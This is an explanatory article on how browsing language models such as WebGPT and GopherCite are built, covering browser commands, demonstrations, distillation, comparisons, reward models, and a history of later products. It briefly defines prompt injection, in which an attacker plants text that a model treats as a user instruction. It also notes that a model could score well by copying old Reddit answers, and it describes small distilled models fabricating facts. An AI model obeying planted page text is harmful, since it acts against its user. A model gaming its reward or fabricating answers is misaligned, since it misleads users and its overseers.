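# Training language models to browse the web with human feedback, and releasing them as products

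## What a browsing model is, and how the first ones led to products

A browsing model is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and answers from what it reads. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Some browsing models also click buttons, type into forms and buy things. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, described one of the first browsing models, WebGPT, in December 2021. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all had browsing products on the market.

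*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is old by the standards of the field, but it remains the best place to learn how such a system works. It describes the whole procedure, from the design of the browser to the collection of human judgements. Companies have rarely published as much about the products that followed.

### What goes wrong without a browser

On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data, which its developers gathered before some cut-off date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced web access for ChatGPT, acknowledged that this information can be out of date and is the same for every user. By September 2023, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* told users that ChatGPT was "no longer limited to data before September 2021", the gap had reached two years. Newer training data narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and it can't supply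 facts that were never in any training set, such as this afternoon's train times or a company's own files.

Training on prediction also favours text that sounds likely, so where the data are thin the model will often produce a plausible invention, which researchers call a hallucination. A wrong date is worded as confidently as a right one, and the reader has nothing to check it against.

Nakano and colleagues wanted to train their model on people's judgements of its answers. They noted that judging the accuracy of an answer without references is difficult, even with a search engine, and often takes expertise. So they required the model to collect passages while it browsed and to cite them. The references also help readers, but their original purpose was to make the human judgements more reliable.

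A citation can support a claim but doesn't guarantee that it is true, because the web page can be wrong or the model can misread it. A claim is supported if the cited passage is sufficient to back it, whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose someone asks whether a passport with four months left on it is valid for a holiday in Turkey. A model without a browser answers from the travel pages in its training data, which may be years old or may concern travellers of another nationality. A browsing model runs a search, gets a list of results, opens a government's travel advice, scrolls to the entry requirements and copies the sentence on passport validity. If that sentence applies to passports of another nationality, the model can search again. Then it writes a short answer with a link. Each command the model gives the browser is called an action, the text or picture that comes back is an observation,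 and the complete run from the question to the final answer is an episode.

### How a model learns to do this

Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. As it gets better at prediction, it picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reading comprehension. Nakano and colleagues relied heavily on pre-training. Their model could already read a passage and compose a paragraph before they taught it to browse, but it could not operate their browser because the commands did not appear in ordinary text.

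Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, which developers choose for a particular job. For browsing, the obvious examples are demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of a person doing the task with the model's tools. Training the model to imitate them is called behaviour cloning. It gets a model started, but it teaches the model to do what the person did, which is not quite the same as giving a good answer. Nakano and colleagues thought it was unlikely to make a model much better than the people it copies.

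Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains the model on the results of its own attempts at the task. Each finished attempt, called an episode, receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. In RL, researchers call the model a policy, a rule for choosing the next action given what the browser has just returned.

The hard part is then deciding what number to give each answer. If the question is what year a bridge opened, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one, which makes the reward checkable. But WebGPT also answered questions with no answer key, such as why society came to treat certain words as "bad". For these, developers use human feedback. People judge which of two answers to the same question is better, and each judgement is called a comparison. The developers use many comparisons to train a separate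 reward model, which gives any new answer a score that predicts what people would prefer. Because the score is based on preference, it tracks truth only so far as the people making the comparisons could tell what was true.

### Retrieving, browsing and acting

Developers have connected language models to outside information in three ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the model.

In retrieval, separate software uses the user's question to fetch a few passages, and the model writes its answer from them. REALM and RAG, two systems from 2020 that Nakano and colleagues discuss as earlier work, are of this type, and the research behind them focused on finding better passages for a given query. OpenAI released a simple version alongside ChatGPT's browser in 2023. It was a plugin, or add-on tool, that searched a person's or company's own documents and added the best matches to the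 conversation. Because the plugin only looked things up, OpenAI saw no concern about external effects, and named privacy and permission to use the data as the main risk. The drawback of retrieval is that the model cannot search again when the passages are poor. If those in the passport case concern the wrong nationality, it cannot search for others.

When browsing, the model itself writes the search query, picks a result, follows links and decides when it has read enough. Nakano and colleagues used an existing search engine, Microsoft's Bing, to fetch documents and focused on teaching a model to use it, reasoning that people do this well and a model can copy them. Browsing involves a longer chain of decisions, any of which can go wrong, so the model needs the training described above. Such a model still only reads. ChatGPT's 2023 browser could send only GET requests, which ask for a page,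 so it could not submit forms. OpenAI said this restriction "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain safety risks.

A model that acts also changes things on websites. After reading the passport rules, it might fill in the renewal application, and OpenAI lists passport renewal forms among the tasks users can now give ChatGPT. Its errors are also different, because a reader can catch a false sentence about passport validity before relying on it, but a form submitted with the wrong birth date is already in someone else's records.

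A single product may offer more than one of these. In October 2026 OpenAI updated its ChatGPT extension for Google's Chrome browser, and as Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reported, the company drew the line between two modes. In Chat mode ChatGPT can gather information from the tabs a user has open; in Work mode it can also operate them. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a comparison of three couches by dimensions, material, delivery time and return policy, which needs only reading. Another asks ChatGPT to fill out an event registration form "and stop before submitting", which is acting with the last step left to the person. (Reading tabs that the user chose and opened is arguably closer to retrieval than to browsing, since the model did not pick the pages.)

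### From research systems to products

Four early systems, each from a different laboratory, appeared between December 2021 and August 2022. They did not all share WebGPT's design. GopherCite, for example, worked by retrieval from search results. When OpenAI brought browsing to ChatGPT in spring 2023, it credited WebGPT, GopherCite, LaMDA and an earlier version of BlenderBot as its motivation.

| Date | System | Developer | What was new |
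|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | OpenAI | Model searches, opens pages and quotes them through text commands |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | Dialogue model consults a search tool, a calculator and a translator |
| March 2022 | GopherCite | DeepMind | Answers come with word-for-word quotations as evidence |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | Public chatbot searches the web and collects users' feedback |
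| March 2023 | ChatGPT browsing | OpenAI | Web reading inside a mass-market chatbot |
| October–December 2024 | ChatGPT search | OpenAI | Web search as a regular part of ChatGPT |
| January 2025 | Operator | OpenAI | Model works websites from screenshots, with mouse and keyboard |
| February 2025 | Deep research | OpenAI | 5 to 30 minutes of browsing for one cited report |
| July 2025 | Comet | Perplexity | A complete browser built around an assistant |
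| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Research and website actions in one system |
| August 2025 | Claude in Chrome | Anthropic | Extension that works inside the user's own browser |
| September 2025 | Gemini in Chrome | Google | Assistant built into Chrome, in a wider US release |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | OpenAI's own browser, with an optional agent mode |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | Longer tasks across files, connected apps and a remote browser |
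| August 2026 | Browser in Claude Cowork | Anthropic | A separate browser for Claude in its desktop app |

For about two years, the products mostly read web pages. ChatGPT's browser was first released to a small group of users from a waiting list. OpenAI suspended it in summer 2023, then made it a standard feature for paying customers that October. Search followed in 2024, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* describes it as one of the company's most-used features. OpenAI changed direction with Operator, which worked from screenshots, so in principle it could use any site that a person could, including clicking buttons that commit the user to something.

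OpenAI later retired three of the names in the table but kept the abilities behind them in other products. Operator's core functions moved into the new agent's virtual browser, according to the 17 July 2025 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* release notes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs people to ChatGPT Work instead. Atlas closed in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed its users to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension.

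ChatGPT Work is the name of two products, as the programmer Willison (2026) found in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*. One runs in the cloud, and the other works with files and programs on the user's own computer. The cloud version has a full Chrome browser that runs without a visible window. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes using it for small tasks, such as checking whether a restaurant has a table, or finding a tracking number in the user's email and looking up the parcel on a public page. At launch in July 2026, this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. By 25 August, OpenAI was letting Plus and Pro subscribers log in to some sites themselves and then let ChatGPT continue.

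Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also offers two routes. It first launched Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, on 26 August 2025, according to its *Claude in Chrome release notes*, and declared it generally available exactly a year later. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude can now act there without asking the user to approve every step. On the same day, Anthropic gave Claude a separate browser inside Cowork, the part of its desktop app for longer tasks. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says the extension suits pages the user already has open and is signed in to, while the separate browser is for work the user wants to hand off and cannot see the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords.

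The most useful question about any of the current products is probably whose browser the model uses. In a separate browser, the model starts with none of the user's logins, and the user decides which to add. In the user's own browser, it starts with access to every account that is signed in, which makes it more useful but also means a mistake can do more damage. OpenAI and Anthropic also treat the browser partly as a fallback. ChatGPT may instead use a connected app, a direct link between programs, when one can do the job, and Anthropic recommends Claude's browser for portals that have no such link.

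Google stopped its research prototype, Project Mariner, in May 2026 and now offers ordinary users the Gemini assistant in Chrome. Perplexity, which began with AI search, offers the Comet browser. Comet may have been the most heavily used of the dedicated browsers. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* cites data from the security firm HUMAN that attributed roughly 47 percent of measured agent traffic on the web in May 2026 to Comet and 20.3 percent to Atlas. Those figures predate ChatGPT Work, so they are a poor guide to who leads now.

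### The order of work

Developers build a browsing model in roughly the same order each time, because most steps depend on earlier ones. They first need a browser that both the model and people can operate, so that people can provide demonstrations for the model to learn from. Once the model can browse passably, they can collect comparisons of its answers, train a reward model on them and optimise against it, watching for the point where the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving. For questions with known answers, they can instead use a reward based on checking the answer. For long reports, they can use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or another model uses for grading. Then they have to check whether the answers are correct and whether the cited passages support them.

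Limits on side effects come early in this sequence, because a model that trains on the live web can affect real sites from its first episode. A model that can fill in forms, buy things or send messages needs more safeguards, above all confirmation, in which the system asks the user to approve an action before carrying it out. Any model that reads strangers' pages also needs some defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Developers usually release the product in stages, and they tend to return to one of the earlier steps because of what the first users run into.

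## Building the browser and teaching the model to use it

Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT a text-only browser because GPT-3, the model it is built on, could only read and write text. Software describes the screen in words, and the model replies with a single command. The software then carries out the command and returns a new description, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches the limit on commands.

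### The commands and the written memory

The commands cover roughly what a person does with a keyboard and a mouse wheel when looking something up.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search (query) | Sends the query to Bing and shows a page of results |
| Clicked on link (number) | Opens the link with that number |
| Find in page (text) | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote (text) | Saves the passage as a reference, if it occurs on the current page |
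| Scrolled down or up (1, 2 or 3) | Moves that many steps through the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops browsing without an answer |

If the model writes anything else, the browser ignores it but still counts it as an action.

When the model follows a link, a script fetches the page, strips out the clutter and converts the rest to plain text. The script numbers each link so that the model can click on it, and adds the domain name to links that lead to other sites. It replaces each picture with its written description, if there is one. PDF files are also converted to text, and if a page fails to load, the model sees an error message.

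Before each command, the model reads a summary of the browser's state. The summary contains the question, the quotes saved so far, a list of past actions, the title of the current page, the text at the current scroll position and the number of actions left. Each step starts with a fresh context containing only this summary, so the model no longer has the text of an earlier page unless it saved that text as a quote.

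The Quote command saves passages for the model to use later, and these passages also serve as the references that people check. The model writes out a passage, or only its opening and closing words to save space, and the browser looks for it on the current page, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. The browser stores the passage, with the page's title and domain, only if it finds a match, so the model can't save a made-up quotation.

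Browsing ends when the model issues an End command, reaches the maximum number of actions or fills the space for references. Nakano and colleagues set the maximum at 100 actions when they tested the system. During reinforcement learning they chose it at random between 20 and 100, which presumably gave the model practice with both low and high limits.

If the model has saved at least one quote, it moves on to the answering phase. It then receives only the question and the numbered quotes, each with its page title and domain, and writes an answer from them. It can also use what it learned in pre-training, so some sentences in the answer may not be supported by any quote, even if all the quotes are genuine.

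### One episode, command by command

Nakano and colleagues show the state of the browser partway through an episode about training neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The first four rows below follow their example. The last four are invented to illustrate how such an episode might end.

| Command | What happens | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Search: how to train crows to bring you gifts | Bing's results appear, each with a number | 99 |
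| Clicked on link 1 | A page called "Gifts From Crows" opens | 98 |
| Quote | The browser saves a sentence about crows giving gifts to humans | 97 |
| Back | The results appear again | 96 |
| Clicked on link 0 | An article on making friends with crows opens | 95 |
| Find in page: feed | The page jumps to the first mention of feeding | 94 |
| Quote | The browser saves a passage on feeding crows regularly | 93 |
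| End: Answer | Browsing stops and the answering phase begins | 92 |

After the fourth command, the summary shows the same page of results as after the first, but it now contains one quote and a list of four past actions. Without that list, the model could easily click on the same link again, because it has no other record of having visited the page. The list gives the page's title and domain rather than its link number, because a link number is meaningless on any other page.

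The saved sentence describes crows as unusual in giving gifts to people but gives no advice on how to encourage them, so it doesn't answer the question. The model has to learn to judge when what it has saved isn't enough and another result is worth opening. In the invented ending, it finds the missing advice and stops with 92 actions left. It then writes a short answer from two quotes, without access to either page.

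### Keeping the answers out of reach

Most of the training questions came from ELI5, a collection of questions that people had asked on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A model with a live search engine may well find the original thread by searching for the wording of a question. It could then do well by copying the top answer, and training would teach it to find old threads rather than to do research. Copying would also spoil one of the main tests, which compared the model's answers with the highest-voted ones on Reddit.

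Nakano and colleagues removed every search result and link that led to Reddit or the question-and-answer site Quora. Because other sites copy threads from these sites, they also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or with the reference answer, if there was one, and showed the model an error message instead. They blocked trivia websites in the same way when they tested the model on TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions.

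The ten-word rule is crude. It misses pages that paraphrase the Reddit answer, and it can't match pages against a question of fewer than ten words. It also blocks some harmless pages that happen to quote the same sentence, but that seems acceptable, since the model can find another page on most topics.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) took a different approach to the problem in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which describes GopherCite, the question-answering system they built at DeepMind. When they tested it on ELI5, they dropped the questions whose top search results linked to the forum. This leaves the search results unchanged but addresses the problem only during testing.

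A model can also know an answer from pre-training, and filtering pages won't catch this. In *OpenSeeker*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) automatically generated questions for a search model and discarded every question that a strong language model could answer without tools. They then gave the same language model the relevant facts for each remaining question and discarded the questions it still couldn't answer, since these were probably broken.

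### What later systems changed

Instead of browsing, GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search word for word. For each top result, the model reads as much of the page as fits and writes candidate answers from that page alone. A reward model picks the best candidate. Menick and colleagues didn't have to teach their model to search, so they could concentrate on reading. Their model took in up to 4,096 tokens (fragments of words) of uncurated page text, while WebGPT's answering phase gets only a few extracts. Like other retrieval systems, though, GopherCite does not search a second time, and Menick and colleagues called WebGPT's richer searching "an exciting, complementary direction" to their own.

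GopherCite also handles quotations differently, writing its answer and evidence as one string in a fixed pattern, `%<claim>%(document title)%[quotation]%`. Inside the square brackets, the software can restrict the model to words that continue an actual passage of the source, which makes the quotation exact, though it may still be the wrong one. When the model produced its own quotations under this restriction, before any fine-tuning, human raters found its answers to ELI5 questions both plausible and supported 20.7 percent of the time. That rose to 42.1 percent when a simple text-matching program chose the evidence, although that program also had eight attempts to pick from.

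GopherCite writes its claim before the supporting quotation, whereas WebGPT collects quotations before it writes its answer. GopherCite's order makes it easy to supply evidence for a claim someone else has written, but it also means the model looks for support after it has made the claim. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence need not be the reason the model gave that answer.

WebGPT's written summary makes most sense when a model can hold only a few pages of text at once. By August 2025 that limit was much higher. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download, with a browsing tool and a context of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel. A context that long lets the developer keep the whole browsing episode in it, including every query and page.

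The commands have become simpler too. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use three: search, open and find. Search returns titles, addresses and short excerpts, open fetches the full document, and find locates an exact string in it. They argue that all three are needed because a model with only search must rely on incomplete excerpts, while one with only search and open has to scan long documents for a single name or date. *RIVO* (October 2026) uses the same three tools, but its open command can also show a chosen range of lines, which replaces scrolling.

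None of the three tools saves quotations, because the text stays in the model's context. Citations therefore depend on the model correctly referring back to text it may have read tens of thousands of words earlier, without the browser check that WebGPT had.

A long context also fills up with menus, advertisements and pages that turned out to be useless. One remedy, used in *WebExplorer* (2025), is to have a second language model read each page. The browsing tool takes a web address and a question about the page, and the second model returns an answer. This keeps the main model's context short, but the main model receives only the answer, so it has little chance of catching what the second model missed.

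Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, go back to something closer to WebGPT's summary. They argue that a model working from an ever-growing transcript has to learn to search well while also learning to keep track of what it has seen. When such a model returns the wrong documents, the reward often can't show whether it searched badly or found the right page and then forgot it. They therefore moved the record-keeping into the surrounding software, which they call the harness.

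Harness-1 is a search model that passes a set of documents to another model, which writes the answer. The software around the search model, called the harness, keeps a pool of everything found so far and a shortlist of up to 30 documents. The model tags each shortlisted document with one of four levels of importance. The harness stores the full text of every document outside the model's context and shows the model only the four sentences of each search result that best match the query. It also lists names and dates that occur in more than one document, which can point to a connection worth following. The model can write down a claim for the harness to check against stored documents, and the harness records the verdict. The model still decides what to search for, which documents to keep, what to check and when to stop.

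In training, many early attempts at hard questions ended with an empty shortlist, so they all earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the harness fill the shortlist with the top eight results of the first successful search, so the model's task became improving an existing list.

Across eight collections of test questions, Harness-1's final shortlist contained on average 73 percent of the relevant documents, compared with about 62 percent for the next-best open search model. The same average was about 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 76 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which are larger models. This is a strong result for a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it is hard to say how much of it comes from the notes, because the rival search models differ from Harness-1 in both training and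 record-keeping.

All of these designs convert the page to text and lose some of it. *Sibyl* (2024), a system whose browser converts pages to plain text, tells the model in its instructions that it cannot submit forms or type into text boxes. The conversion also removes layout and pictures. Operator avoided these losses by working from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, so the model saw the page as its designers meant people to see it.

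There is some evidence that screenshots help. *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models* describes a model that received both a screenshot and the page's underlying code. On a set of simulated web tasks, such as finding an email and forwarding it, the model beat the best earlier methods that had learned from recorded examples using the code alone. It also had a large new training set, so the improvement can't all be credited to the screenshots. Text is probably still better for reading a long article, which would take many screenshots to cover. Screenshots matter more when the model has to click and type on live sites.

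### Teaching by example

To teach WebGPT its browsing commands, Nakano and colleagues paid contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree, to answer questions using the same browser, and recorded what they did. They collected 6,209 demonstrations, of which 5,711 were for ELI5 questions. The rest were mostly for trivia, school science questions and questions written by the researchers' own testers. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, so the full set took about 1,550 hours.

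The contractors used a graphical version of the browser, with buttons and a scrollable page, instead of typing commands. As a rule, it showed them the same information the model received and allowed the same actions. Otherwise, their recorded choices would sometimes depend on things the model couldn't see. For example, if a contractor picked a search result because of a photograph next to it, a model that couldn't see the photograph would have no way to tell why and could only learn to guess.

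Nakano and colleagues made two exceptions. They gave the model a list of its past actions, which they thought people didn't need because people remember what they have just done. They also let the model scroll two or three steps with one command. People weren't used to doing this, so the contractors scrolled one step at a time, and the researchers merged their repeated steps to match. The list only partly makes up for the model's lack of memory. A contractor may choose a query because of something on a page from five steps earlier, but the model's list records only that the page was open.

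Behaviour cloning then turns each demonstration into a series of training examples. For each command the contractor issued, the input is the written summary of the browser's state at that step, and the label, or correct answer, is the command. In the crow example, the fourth input would be the summary after the first quote, and its label would be "Back". In the last training example of each series, the input is the question and quotes, and the label is the contractor's written answer.

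Training adjusts the model to make the labels more probable. In symbols, it reduces the loss

loss = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the summary at step t, aₜ is the contractor's command, π is the probability the model gives to that command, and the sum runs over all the steps in all the demonstrations. If the model gives "Back" a probability of 0.2, that step adds 1.61 to the loss. At 0.8, it adds only 0.22.

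In later systems that keep the whole episode in context, the training text contains web pages as well as commands, so much of the training would go toward predicting web pages. To avoid this, *SearchSwarm* (2026) and *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) leave the returned text out of the loss. The model still reads that text, but it learns to produce only the commands and the written reasoning before each one. The demonstrations include this reasoning because they come from other models that reason in text, whereas the records from WebGPT's contractors showed only their actions.

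Matching the contractors' commands is an imperfect goal, since two different queries can be equally good. Nakano and colleagues held back about 4 percent of the demonstrations to test how well the model predicted commands it hadn't trained on. The quality of the answers, as scored by a reward model, usually kept improving after these predictions had started to get worse. They used the reward model's score to decide when to stop training, and stopped after three passes through the data for the largest model.

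Cloning alone produced a useful browsing model. Nakano and colleagues used output from the largest cloned model, which had not yet been trained on human judgements, to help GPT-3 answer TriviaQA questions. The share of correct answers rose from 58.7 to 69.5 percent.

More demonstrations would have helped, but slowly. Each doubling added about 0.13 to the reward model's score. On that scale, people would prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73 percent of the time, and one with a 0.13-point lead about 53 percent of the time. If the trend continued, reaching a 63 percent preference would take four doublings, or roughly 99,000 demonstrations and 25,000 hours of work. Nakano and colleagues measured the trend by training on parts of their existing data, so this estimate goes well beyond what they tested. Doubling the size of the model added even less, about 0.09. These small gains probably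 help explain why developers looked for cheaper examples.

### Cheaper examples

Menick and colleagues had people judge answers instead of writing them. They gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, a few examples of answers with quotations and used it to generate tens of thousands more. Contractors marked the good ones, which left about 5,000 for training. After only 60 training steps, the largest model quoted word for word about three quarters of the time, even without the software that forces quotations to be exact. Menick and colleagues stopped training that early to preserve the model's general abilities and the variety of its answers.

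This works only if the model can already do the task some of the time. Gopher could, because GopherCite's task was to read a page and answer in a particular format. The same approach would have been much harder for WebGPT in 2021, when a model had to issue a long series of unfamiliar commands before it produced anything to judge.

By 2026 many models could use a browser, and developers of new search models now commonly train them to copy episodes from a stronger model, called the teacher. Researchers call this distillation. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and gave it about 6,000 questions without showing it the known answers. It worked in a stored copy of part of the web and produced more than 97,000 complete episodes, some with over 100 commands. About 55,000 episodes ended in a correct answer. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model on those, which took about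 eight hours on eight high-end chips.

The resulting model correctly answered 54.8 percent of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed set of documents, compared with 20.8 percent for Nemotron-3-Nano, the existing model from the same family. This gain came from imitation alone, without reinforcement learning. On BrowseComp, a similar test on the live web, the gain was smaller, from 10.6 to 26.3 percent.

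Other projects differ mainly in which episodes they keep.

| Source | Who produced the examples | Number kept | How the developers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Human contractors | 6,209 | Paid trial period with manual checks |
| Menick and colleagues | Gopher, after seeing a few examples | About 5,000 | Raters found them plausible and supported |
| Du and colleagues | A teacher model | 11,700 | Screened the questions beforehand |
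| Li and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | About 55,000 | Correct final answer |

*OffSeeker* (2026) filtered episodes from commercial models more strictly. It removed those with tool errors, faulty formatting or wrong answers, then had a language model judge the quality of the rest, leaving 33,000 episodes. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) kept only the shortest of several correct episodes, which should teach the model not to waste searches. In SearchSwarm, a main model delegates searches to helpers. Its developers tried pairing a strong main model with a weaker helper, reasoning that unreliable help would make the main model plan and check more carefully, and so produce better examples to copy.

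Harder questions and better episodes can apparently make up for a smaller number of episodes. Du and colleagues trained a model similar in size to OpenResearcher's on about a fifth as many episodes, in a single run, and it scored 29.5 percent on BrowseComp. The two projects started from different models, so this isn't a clean comparison.

Filtering by correct answers requires questions with known answers, so it can't sort good explanations from bad ones for questions like those on ELI5. It also lets through lucky guesses. Li and colleagues had access to some recorded episodes for their questions but threw them out, partly because the evidence in them didn't always support the final answer. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit, addresses this by also removing episodes whose citations have no basis in the retrieved text.

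Distillation also brings back the question of what the teacher can see. Jiang and colleagues followed WebGPT's rule: GPT-5.4 produced the examples for Harness-1 in the same harness, with the same tools and notes, that the smaller model would use. Du and colleagues deliberately broke the rule. Their teacher saw the latest page in full but only summaries of earlier ones, which helped it make good decisions, while the model they were training saw every page in full. The summaries contained nothing that wasn't in the original pages, so the model being trained had all the information it needed to reproduce the teacher's choices, but it also had to learn to ignore the clutter.

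A teacher model's knowledge is harder to pass on to a smaller model. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on successful episodes from a 32-billion-parameter model. They tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct one. Training raised the small model's score from 42.3 to only 47.9, while its teacher scored 60.3. The small model also searched less than its teacher, 1.89 times per question compared with 3.02, although one would expect it to search more because it knows less.

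Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the training examples. The teacher often skips a search because it can recall the fact, and the episode passes the filter because the answer is correct. The small model learns to skip the search too, but it can't recall the fact, so it fabricates an answer. WebGPT's contractors also knew things the model couldn't recall, but they were instructed to support their answers with trustworthy references, so they had a reason to look for a source anyway.

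To fix this, Liu and colleagues kept only episodes in which the teacher looked everything up, and dropped those with phrases such as "I remember". The small model's score on HotpotQA rose to 57.6, close to the teacher's, and its searches rose to 2.47 per question. When they made a tenth of its searches fail, its score fell by about 2 points, compared with 12 for the ordinary distilled model.

Letting the small model answer from memory only the 5 percent of queries it was most confident about didn't work well either. Its score fell by 4.8 points, while the teacher's fell by 0.3. Always searching seems to be better for a model this small, but it made little difference on the much harder questions of BrowseComp-Plus, where the model that always searched scored 10.0 and the ordinary distilled one scored 10.1.

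## Collecting human judgements and training a reward model

Nakano and colleagues wanted to train WebGPT to produce better answers, not only to imitate demonstrations. For this, they needed people to judge which of two answers was better, consistently enough for a model to learn from their judgements.

### Judging support instead of truth

If raters had to research for themselves whether, for example, crows remember the faces of people who feed them, one might read an encyclopedia and another a blog post that contradicts it, and their judgements would then differ for reasons that have little to do with the answer they were rating.

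Nakano and colleagues avoided this by asking contractors to judge only whether each claim was supported, either by a reliable reference or because it was common knowledge. Contractors didn't have to do any research, because the passage was already on the screen and they just had to decide whether it was enough to support the claim. Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes judgements more accurate, because the task is easier, and more consistent, because researchers can write an unambiguous procedure for it. The model also needs fewer judgements when they are more consistent.

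A supported claim can still be false. Requiring sources to be "reliable" guards against this to some extent, since contractors also rated how trustworthy the sources were. Nakano and colleagues say they made difficult judgement calls about what counts as trustworthy, and that they don't expect everyone to accept them.

### The comparison procedure

Each comparison had seven steps.

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
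2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

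The ratings in the last two steps used a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better".

Contractors used their own judgement for the final rating but followed a rough order of priority. They gave the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, then to whether it answered the core question, and then to whether it offered other helpful information. Coherence and citation errors came fourth, and irrelevant information came last, unless there was a great deal of it.

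Suppose both answers to the crow question recommend feeding the birds at the same time every day, and both cite an article that says so. The second answer also lists suitable foods, with a source, but claims without a source that crows prefer coins to buttons. The first answer should usually win, because avoiding unsupported information takes priority over adding helpful detail. This order of priorities favours cautious answers. Applied strictly, it would rank an answer that missed the point above one that answered the question but included one unsupported sentence. This is presumably why contractors had some freedom to depart from it.

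For most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required contractors to complete the whole procedure in only a tenth of comparisons, and just the final rating in the rest. Towards the end, they dropped the first step's flags, which they felt contractors were overusing, and required the ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison.

### How much data, and how noisy

Nakano and colleagues collected 21,548 comparisons, almost all on ELI5 questions. At about 10 minutes each, these took roughly 3,600 hours, more than twice the total time spent on the demonstrations. They considered splitting the task into smaller, quicker ones but did not think this would be straightforward.

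OpenAI hired 56 contractors to provide the demonstrations and comparisons, and the five most active produced about half of the data. The "human preferences" in the data are therefore largely those of a few well-educated freelancers working from OpenAI's instructions.

To measure consistency, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. Pairs of contractors agreed 73 percent of the time, with a comparison counted as half an agreement if only one of them chose "equally good". Guessing between the two answers would give 50 percent agreement.

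Disagreement between raters limits how well any reward model can predict their judgements. If ties are ignored and all pairs of answers are equally hard to judge, two raters will agree 73 percent of the time when each picks the more popular answer about 84 percent of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Even a perfect reward model, which always picked the more popular answer, would then disagree with about one judgement in six. If some pairs are harder than others but raters still agree 73 percent of the time overall, it would disagree more often.

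### From comparisons to a score

The reward model learns from these comparisons to score each answer individually. Nakano and colleagues built theirs from the cloned browsing model by removing the last layer, which predicts the next word, and training the model to output a single score instead. It takes in the question and an answer with its references, so its score, like the raters' judgements, is based on the passages the browsing model saved.

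If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same question, the reward model's prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the predicted preferences. A gap of 0 gives a predicted preference of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent.

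Inverting the formula gives gap = ln(p / (1 − p)). In one of Nakano and colleagues' tests, the reward model picked one answer from 64 attempts, and people preferred its pick to an ordinary answer from the cloned model 68 percent of the time. That corresponds to a gap of ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75.

Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions match the judgements. For each comparison it reduces the cross-entropy loss

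loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that people prefer A, and y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. Suppose A's score is one point higher, so p is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising judgement pushes the scores much harder than an expected one.

For a tie, y is 0.5, and the loss is lowest when p is also 0.5, so training on ties moves the two scores closer together. Discarding ties would have lost the information that a rater saw little difference.

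Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model using only the final rating from the seven steps. They merged "much better" with "better", so the training data didn't show how strongly a rater preferred an answer. The model can learn to give two answers very different scores only if raters consistently prefer one kind of answer to the other. Nakano and colleagues also tried training it to predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed steps may still have been worth the time if they made contractors think harder before giving the final rating.

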